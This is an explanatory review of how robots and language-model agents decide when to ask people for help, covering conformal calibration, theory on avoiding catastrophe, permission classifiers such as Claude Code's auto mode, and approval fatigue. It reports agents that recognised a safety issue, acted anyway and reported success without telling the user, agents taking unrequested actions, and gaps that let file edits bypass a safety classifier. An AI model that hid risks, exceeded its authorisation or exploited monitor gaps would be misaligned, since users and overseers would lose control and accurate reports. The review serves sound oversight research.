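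The basic guarantee is an average over new cases and over all the calibration sets the researchers could have drawn. A robot with an unlucky set could do worse for as long as it used that set. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated more strictly, so that the set they had drawn would meet the target with 99% probability. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, this means aiming for about 89%. Labelling 400 cases took them about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

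In the food-sorting task, with a target of 75%, the real robot completed 74% of its runs, compared with 38% when it couldn't ask for help. It asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of runs. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, it chose an acceptable step 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes that the robot can carry it out. KnowNo also met the planning target with GPT-3.5, despite that model's bias towards certain letters, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

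### Calibrating over a whole task

A robot that takes ten steps needs more than a 90% guarantee at each one, because it would get all ten right only 35% of the time if mistakes were independent. The steps also aren't independent samples from the same distribution, since each action determines what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues solved this by giving each calibration run a single score, based on the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option. A threshold low enough for that step is low enough for all the others. Feliren and colleagues extended the idea to routes of any length, with different options at each step. They also divided each step's scores by 2 minus the policy's highest probability, so that a less confident policy gets a longer list.

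The threshold was calibrated on buildings from the policies' training data and tested on new ones. With a target of 90%, calibrating on individual steps kept the right action on the list for only 85% to 89% of steps in one set of routes. Calibrating on whole routes raised this to at least 93% but made the lists longer, increasing the average for one policy from 2.6 to 6.7 options.

The guarantee for complete routes was less robust. When calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes with no right action missing was within 0.2 percentage points of the target on average. In new buildings, that share was below the target in five of six comparisons.

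Feliren and colleagues then simulated requests for help, in which the simulator supplied the right action. Without help, the policy reached its destination in 71.2% of runs. When it asked for help whenever more than eight options remained, it asked at 32.3% of steps and succeeded in 91.1% of runs. When it asked whenever more than one option remained, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs but asked at 68.7% of steps. The researchers note that the coverage results can't be used to certify these assisted runs, because help changes what the robot sees later.

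### Asking for an explanation or a demonstration

KnowNo's list contains possible plans, but the robot may be unable to carry out any of them. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built the list from movements that the robot's policy actually proposes. Their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), works as follows:

1. **Sample.** The policy proposes ten different movements.
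2. **Predict.** A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will see, imagines the outcome of each. Because the policy plans only a short way ahead, the system feeds each predicted image back to it and repeats this until the outcome is clear enough to judge.
3. **Describe.** A vision-language model puts each outcome into words, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The system merges descriptions that mean the same and adds "none of the above".
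4. **Score.** A vision-language model estimates the probability that each option is what the person wants.
5. **Select.** The system keeps every option that passes a conformal threshold.

If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a clarifying question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the overseer to take control and correct its movement.

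Yuan and colleagues calibrated over whole sequences, as KnowNo does, but with a stricter score. Some instructions have more than one acceptable reading. In such cases KnowNo uses the acceptable option with the highest confidence, which guarantees that at least one acceptable option is on the list. UPS uses the one with the lowest confidence:

score = 1 − minᵢ min_y P(y | xᵢ)

Here i runs over the moments when the system checks its options, xᵢ is what it knows at that moment, and y runs over all the options acceptable at that moment. If two readings are acceptable and have confidences of 0.6 and 0.2, KnowNo's score is 0.4 and UPS's is 0.8. The higher score leads to longer lists, but the person sees all the plausible readings instead of relying on the robot's guess.

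The vision-language model was overconfident when asked for probabilities directly, so Yuan and colleagues divided the question into parts. The model lists what the person might mean, gives each meaning a probability, and then judges the options under each meaning:

P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly which movement to choose, the model tends to pick the right-hand hole confidently. If it instead gives a 70% chance that the person is right-handed and a 30% chance that they are left-handed, "none of the above" gets 0.3. With a threshold of 0.25, both the right-hand hole and "none of the above" remain, so the robot asks the person. If the person answers that they are left-handed, only "none of the above"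 remains, and the robot asks for an intervention.

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg and on two tasks with a real arm. They calibrated on 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. Their method of estimating probabilities reached the target with fewer clarifying questions than the alternatives. When the model instead reasoned step by step before giving probabilities, it classified almost every case as ambiguous, so the robot asked nearly every time.

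The table gives success rates for placing a cup in one of two bins, with 20 trials per cell. For the last three methods, a small added network had learned from the overseer's interventions.

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Model chooses a movement, no calibration | 80% | 50% |
| UPS with clarifying questions | 85% | 65% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after learning | 40% | 50% |
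| HG-DAgger, after learning | 50% | 55% |
| UPS, after learning | 90% | 80% |

Most of the gain on clear instructions came from choosing among several movements, but calibration and questions mattered more when the instruction was ambiguous. UPS also used less of the overseer's time. In the cup task, people intervened for 6% of each run on average, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. In the simulated task, the rates for the same three methods were about 6%, 20% and 27%. These figures count a clarifying question as one step of intervention, which seems low because someone has to read and answer it.

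Before learning from interventions, UPS correctly asked for help in 25% of the ambiguous cup trials and chose a wrong movement in 10%. Afterwards it never asked for help and chose a wrong movement in 20%. With 20 trials, wrong movements rose from two to four, which may be chance, but an improved policy may also be harder to check.

The guarantee also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct. Success was somewhat below the target in the nut task and in a real task of fitting a block into a hole. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting precise contact. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the results provide little evidence of how well the threshold would work with new ones.

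### Testing the threshold on complete runs

Conformal lists need a manageable number of options, and a list that contains the right action doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the task. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided both problems by running the robot with each candidate threshold and counting its failures.

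Their system, R2-VLA, adds a small network to a vision-language-action model. From the model's internal state, the network predicts how far the proposed movement is from what an expert would do. When the predicted distance is above the threshold, the robot asks for help and the expert supplies the movement. The model uses stored demonstrations, so the researchers also trained the network on misleading ones, such as a demonstration from a similar scene with a different goal. This training reduced requests from all three models tested and slightly raised average success.

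They set the threshold in five steps:

1. Choose K candidate thresholds in advance.
2. With each one, run the robot on N calibration tasks, including the expert's help, and count the failures, F.
3. Compute p, the probability of seeing F or fewer failures in N runs if the true failure rate were exactly ε, the highest rate the operator will accept. This is a binomial test.
4. Certify the threshold if p is at most δ/K, where δ is the accepted chance of certifying any threshold that is actually too risky.
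5. Use the certified threshold that led to the fewest requests.

Dividing δ by K is a Bonferroni correction, which is needed because, with enough candidates, one that is too risky will eventually pass by luck. The system has to test every candidate because a different threshold changes the robot's path. A higher threshold can even lead to more requests, if the robot gets into trouble it would otherwise have avoided.

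Suppose there are 100 calibration runs, 20 candidate thresholds, a target failure rate of 10%, and a δ of 0.1. Each threshold's p must then be at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. A threshold with two failures has a p of about 0.002 and passes. One with three failures has a p of about 0.008 and does not pass, although its observed failure rate of 3% is far below the target. With only one candidate, p could be as high as 0.1, so the threshold would pass with up to five failures. Testing more thresholds improves the chance of finding one that rarely requires asking the expert, but each has to meet a stricter standard.

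Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks in four groups. A separately trained policy served as the expert. The table gives averages over the four groups.

| Model | Success without help | Success with R2-VLA | Success with random requests at the same rate | Share of decisions sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 54.9% | 20.8% |
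| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 60.3% | 33.3% |

The learned signal was much better than asking at random. But with π₀-FAST, the expert made almost half of the decisions, which is a lot of help for a 9.2-percentage-point rise in success. Liu and colleagues took their ten candidate thresholds from a narrow band around the 60th percentile of the predictor's scores. A threshold that led to far fewer requests might have passed the test, but they didn't try one. Using 400 calibration runs instead of 50 also lowered π₀-FAST's request rate from 55.1% to 45.9%, because with more runs the test could certify thresholds with a smaller margin.

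R2-VLA met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. In the twelfth, it succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%, which the researchers suggest may be due to the limited number of test runs. That explanation is hard to accept given the calibration figures. With 200 calibration runs, ten thresholds and δ = 0.05, a threshold passes at a target of 80% only if it has at most 25 failures, a success rate of at least 87.5%. Yet in the three task groups where π₀-FAST had that target, its success rate in testing was between 78.9% and 83.2%.

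The researchers applied the same procedure to a simpler signal, the visual distance between the current scene and the stored demonstrations. In one group of tasks, the resulting threshold led to 72.6% success, below the 80% target. A robot with that success rate would fail about 55 times in 200 runs, and the chance of 25 failures or fewer is below one in 100,000. Probably either the calibration runs were easier than the test runs, or no threshold passed and the researchers used one anyway. Their algorithm has no rule for when no threshold passes. The statistical argument is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that it held in practice.

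### Can the total risk go to zero?

A fixed failure rate is acceptable when sorting food but not when mistakes are irreversible. A system with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether a system could learn from an overseer so that its total chance of disaster, not just its chance per step, becomes as low as the overseer's.

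In their model, the system meets a situation xₜ at each step t and either acts or asks. Asking reveals the overseer's action, m(xₜ), which the system then takes. Let μₜ(x, y) be the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x. The system never observes this probability. Its regret after T steps is the difference between the overseer's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout and its own:

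R_T = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Plaut and colleagues proved that, under two main assumptions, the expected regret can go to zero as the number of steps T grows, while the share of steps on which the system asks also goes to zero.

- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the system uses the overseer's answer from situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. The system needs to measure distances but doesn't need to know L.
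- **The overseer's policy is learnable.** It must belong to a known class of policies that isn't too varied, in one of two technical senses (finite Littlestone or VC dimension). With the weaker of these conditions, situations also mustn't concentrate too heavily in a few places.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the overseer's answers, which keeps mistakes rare. At each step it usually picks a policy according to these weights and looks at the action that policy proposes. It takes the action only if the overseer has chosen the same one in a similar enough situation, which keeps any mistake small. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random from time to time so that the weights keep improving.

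The guarantee gets much weaker as the number of dimensions, n, increases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps with a query after T steps falls as T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million steps, that is 10% with one dimension and 72% with ten. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to T^(−1/(2n+2)), which gives about 3% and 53% for the same two cases. These results are therefore only useful for a system whose representation has very few dimensions.

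The representation also has to put situations that need different actions far apart. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risk, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded only size would break the similarity assumption. An encoding that doesn't distinguish glass from plastic has the same problem.

Plaut and colleagues also proved in 2024 that similarity isn't enough without a learnable policy. If a line is divided into many short sections, each with its own right action, an answer in one section gives no information about the next. When the number of sections grows faster than the number of queries, the system has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess lowers its chance of avoiding catastrophe only slightly, but it makes so many that the chance goes to zero, even though the overseer is perfectly safe. In this setting,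 a system either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

A useful system must do more than avoid catastrophe, so the 2025 paper extends the result to environments with rewards and actions that can't be undone. It gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system can't learn which is better by trial and error, because its first choice is permanent, but it can ask an overseer. Plaut and colleagues proved that the system's average reward can approach the overseer's while queries become rare. Two 2019 results, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, assumed a finite number of situations, so the system could eventually ask about each one.

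### When no reliable overseer is available

These theorems all compare the system with its overseer. If the overseer would eventually cause a catastrophe, the system can cause one too and still have zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need an overseer who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to use AI. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when things look dangerous. Its safety guarantee requires that mentors never cause the bad event, even when they take over in a situation that other policies created. This is a strong requirement, because a mentor may take over too late. The method has not yet been tested in experiments.

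In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied a system that has no overseer and can either follow an existing policy or do nothing, where doing nothing always gives a reward of zero. The policy works in familiar situations, but elsewhere its losses can be arbitrarily large. They proved that a system that always acts on its first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. Their cautious algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar situations and stops acting where the evidence already shows harm. Its average regret goes to zero if situations keep coming from a fixed distribution. If every situation is far from familiar ones, there is no safe way to learn, so no algorithm can guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

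Doing nothing also has to be safe. This is a reasonable assumption for a robot arm above a table, but a car that stops making decisions on a motorway will crash.

### What the guarantees assume

Calibration requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases. The new buildings in Feliren and colleagues' study show what can happen when they don't. Feliren and colleagues point to methods that give more weight to the calibration cases most like the new ones, but these methods require knowing how much more common each kind of case has become. In R2-VLA, the robot's own behaviour changes when it adds the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations, so the old threshold is no longer certified. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate with fresh runs after each update and divide δ among the rounds. Plaut and colleagues' theorems don't use calibration cases and, under the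 stronger learnability condition, hold for any sequence of situations.

The guarantee also depends on the overseer's answers. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that people always choose the right option when it is on the list. R2-VLA's calibration allows for expert mistakes, because it includes the expert's help and counts a run as a failure even if the expert caused it. But this only works if the expert is as good in use as during calibration, and a person who has answered questions all day may not be. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier method, ConformalDAgger, that keeps adjusting its threshold during use to follow changes in the expert's behaviour.

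Finally, a guarantee about an average can hide failures concentrated in one kind of case. Suppose 95% of a robot's deliveries are plastic cups and 5% are glasses. If it delivers every cup safely and breaks every glass, its success rate is 95%, which meets a 90% target. KnowNo's stricter calibration doesn't prevent this, because it only protects against an unlucky calibration set. An engineer could calibrate separately for glasses, but only if the robot can detect when it is holding one. This would take at least nine labelled glass cases for a 90% conformal guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

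## How do software agents choose which actions to put to a person?

Most people now encounter action queries when they use a language-model agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to edit files, run commands, send email or buy things. Before some of these calls, the agent shows the user the planned action and waits for approval or refusal. Developers mostly choose these calls using written rules and models' judgements rather than calibrated thresholds like KnowNo's. A fixed list can specify which actions need approval, a second model can judge each action, or the agent can decide when to ask. Many products combine all three.

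### Fixed lists

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers gave every type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the system asks the user. Scrolling is "never irreversible", so the system does it without asking. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", because a click can open a menu or place an order, so the system passes the action to a second model.

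An agent that consults a person only about a list of irreversible actions will ask few questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's API and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls using only the context of each one.

Developers also consider what an action affects and how expensive it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends more scrutiny for actions that affect other people or outside systems, expensive actions, and anything the agent hasn't done before in that setting. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting any workflow or writing anywhere else in the home directory, since writing there could change the agent's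 own permissions.

A list based on irreversibility doesn't cover reading private data, because reading a bank statement changes nothing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. A list that allows all reads would therefore let agents see data that most of these respondents want to withhold.

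The developer usually writes the list of actions that need a person's approval. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) argues that website owners should help set the rules, since a bank's site needs different approvals than a news site does. Users can also write their own rules, but they may not decide much in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The agent asked one group to approve each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

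The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They also let through 60% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything one at a time. Nine tenths of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because a participant had approved that particular action. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't show why rule-writers approved more. Unrequested actions can also be welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which almost everyone in every group approved.

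### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before running most commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in it on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles each tool call:

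1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do calls covered by the user's own "always allow" rules, unless a rule is so broad that it would allow almost any code to run.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and undo them through version control.
3. Every other call goes to a classifier, a language model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous.
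4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the call, it considers the same information again and reasons step by step.
5. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. The user gets a prompt only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, unless the agent decides to ask sooner.

In auto mode, the overseer is mostly another model. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

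The classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, which users and administrators can edit. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" of a code project doesn't authorise an agent to delete the copies on a shared server.

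Anthropic measured how often the classifier blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

| Test set | Error measured | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

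The second pass can only remove flags, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

Even a 0.4% false alarm rate matters when danger is rare. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be unnecessary. This is a good reason to send a block back to the agent first instead of interrupting a person each time.

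Claude Code's auto mode treats all project edits as safe, so its classifier doesn't check them. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on tasks with deliberately unclear permissions. According to a summary in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that bypassed the classifier, and every unsafe one among them went through. An agent can often get the same result by editing a file as by running a command, so the rule leaves a large gap. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, but it didn't mention a change to this rule in its August announcement.

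Models also vary in how well they judge whether an action is authorised. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested this with 40 scenarios, each in four versions that differed in what the user had authorised. A classifier that judged only how dangerous an operation looks would give the same answer for all four versions.

Users may not know that a model is reviewing actions for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying them. They found no way to turn this off other than blocking the tool. OpenAI's Codex had a visible setting for automatic review that was off by default. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, while its agent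 mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser.

### When the agent decides to ask

An agent can also stop because it judges that it needs help. In Magentic-UI, this judgment depends on a short written description of the user, which the lead agent reads when it assigns work. According to the description, the user can clarify the task or help when the agent is stuck, but only after the other agents have done their best.

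Mozannar and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 162 research questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user had extra information about each task, the system asked for help in 10% of tasks and its success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. When the simulated user was simply a stronger model, the system asked for help in 4.3% of tasks and succeeded in 42.6%. Questions can't account for all of the improvement, because the simulated user also commented on the plan before work began, and the version with extra information supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

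In real use, agents stop mostly for reasons other than risk. Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped in 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for passwords or access (12%). It stopped to get approval before an action only 11% of the time. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but cautions that these figures don't show whether it asks at the right moments.

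*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a separate test of four coding agents, in which Claude Code asked a person something in 11 of 180 steps, or about 6%.

An agent may also fail to ask about a danger that it can recognise. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-use agents, which operate ordinary websites and programs, pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, which made the action harmful in one of the two. When asked directly about the same pages, with step-by-step reasoning on, the models answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and on 9% to 15% of harmless ones. Yet most of the harms they caused when carrying out the tasks were ones they flagged when asked directly. Some wrote that there might be a safety issue, confirmed the action anyway, and reported success without telling the user about the issue.

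This suggests that the problem is partly timing. A model working towards a goal doesn't reliably check whether it should continue, even if it would answer correctly when asked. A separate review before each risky action ensures that the question is asked every time. This is a strong argument for using a second reviewer, even one no more capable than the agent.

### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

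Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither number measures how carefully users read the prompts. Suppose 3 in every 100 requests are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only those three approves 97%. So does a user who reads nothing and refuses three at random, but that user approves nearly all the dangerous requests.

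Other evidence suggests that many people no longer read requests carefully. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A plan shows how the agent has understood the task, so the user can judge it against what they wanted, whereas a single command may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine,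 but approving it authorises whatever code is in that file.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Before auto mode became the default, users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that go wrong more often.

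### Planting dangerous requests

Researchers can test whether people are reading requests by mixing known dangerous ones with known harmless ones and comparing the approval rates. Someone who isn't reading will approve both at about the same rate. A low approval rate for dangerous requests doesn't by itself show that someone is reading, because they could be refusing everything.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoices into a file and later asked to send that file to the auditor. A prompt that described only the last step hid the problem, because the tool, the recipient and the filename all looked fine.

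Each group of 20 people saw a different kind of prompt. The gap is the difference between the two approval rates, in percentage points.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 | 38.6 s |
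| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 | 33.2 s |

People given the short description were paying some attention, because otherwise the gap would have been near zero. Many of their mistakes came from missing information, since unsafe approvals fell as the prompts showed more. The benefit of organising the facts around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the prompt that did this reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. People took at least twice as long to answer either of the fuller prompts as the short one.

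Anthropic's study had a much worse result. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is close to the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in everyday use.

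The two studies probably differ largely because of how often participants saw dangerous actions. Half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look closely. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones, which is more like real work. But they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer would be. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused.

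Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Replacing people with a classifier also lets some dangerous actions through. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Using a classifier only to select questions for a person may not help much either. In a third group in Yan's study, a model reviewed each action first and correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, but participants still approved 46% of them.

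### Do the answers train the agent?

Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses approvals and refusals in Claude Code to train its models. It took the flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to "data use for training and analysis", but doesn't say what data the training uses. It did use refusals to build the classifier's test set, whose 52 real actions came from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

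Some research systems use people's answers without retraining the model. Michael and Roesner describe two, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that turn each decision into a rule for later requests. Two other proposals also update their rules from users' choices but give users no way to prevent or reverse the updates. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask. Magentic-UI can turn a finished task into a reusable plan that includes anything the user said during the task.

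Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend that systems distinguish refusing one action from rejecting the whole approach. Anthropic's study shows that approvals could be misleading as training data. If a developer had used the testers' answers to the planted prompts as labels, 910 of the 1,053 would have marked a dangerous command as acceptable.

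## How do the answers change the policy?

When an expert refuses an action, that stops it only once. To change what the policy does next time, the system has to turn the answer into training data, a reward or a record the policy can consult. How much the policy can learn depends on what the answer contains.

| Answer | What enters the data or loss | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Correct action | The situation, paired with the overseer's action | What to do there |
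| Takeover | A series of such pairs, and the moment it began | How to recover, and that the steps just before were probably going wrong |
| Approval or veto | The situation, the proposed action, and a yes or no | Whether that action is acceptable, but not what would be better |
| Preference | Two actions or movements, with the better one marked | Which to favour, but not whether either is good enough |
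| Corrected feature | The right value of a feature in that situation | How to encode similar situations, but not how to act in them |

A corrected feature affects behaviour only through the layer that uses it, so LICORICE retrains its action layer after each round of concept labels.

Yes-or-no answers carry little information, especially when some are wrong. In *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to read such answers from the brain signals of people watching a simulated robot. The classifier was right 55% to 73% of the time, and even at 70% accuracy an answer carries at most about 0.12 bits. A network learned to predict whether the person would judge an action good, and the policy took the action with the most favorable prediction.

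The robot asked only when it had little evidence about an action. If g and b are the amounts of evidence that the action is good and bad, the robot's confidence is (g + b)/(g + b + 2). Nine units of each give a confidence of 0.9, so the robot can stop asking about an action even when the answers conflict. With at most 1,000 answers, the policy seldom finished its task, but it gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point.

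To limit the effect of wrong answers, Wang and colleagues kept a second store of answers that matched the network's confident predictions, and trained on both stores. This filters out noise but also reinforces the network's existing confident mistakes.

### Giving interventions more weight

The most direct way to use a correct action is to add it to the data and train again, as DAgger does. But when a robot mostly works alone, corrections make up a small share of the data, and the rest includes the mistakes that led to them. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems with Sirius, a system in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over when necessary.

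Sirius sorts recorded steps into four classes: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's ordinary steps, and the robot's steps just before an intervention. It then chooses the share of training that each class should have. Interventions get half, the steps before them get none, demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot steps get the remainder. The weight of a step in class c is its target share divided by its actual share:

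w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

L = −average of w(c)·log π(a|s)

The loss is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, except that each step contributes in proportion to its weight. Suppose the data is one five-step run in which the robot controls steps 1 to 4 and the person takes over at step 5. Only step 4 is treated as the lead-up to the takeover.

| Steps | Class | Actual share | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
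| 1–3 | Ordinary robot steps | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 4 | Just before the intervention | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Intervention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Step 5 counts three times as much as each of steps 1 to 3, and the policy doesn't copy step 4 at all. The real system ignores the 15 steps before each takeover, or about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time.

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on a real robot arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. After three rounds of work and retraining, they ran 32 trials of each policy and report a success rate 27% higher than that of earlier methods. They trained each method once and used a single operator, so the result may depend on that person's habits. In simulation, giving interventions half the weight worked best. The policy made poor use of them when they had less weight, and its training data probably had too little variety when they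 had more.

*ARMADA* (2025) describes a later system with its own failure detector. Over three rounds, the system reduced its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But it needed more help than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

A policy that copies interventions also copies the overseer's clumsiness. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, imitation teaches the car to brake hard, when it should have avoided the situation. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore used the decision to intervene as a reward signal:

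rₜ = −1 if the overseer takes over at step t + 1, and 0 otherwise

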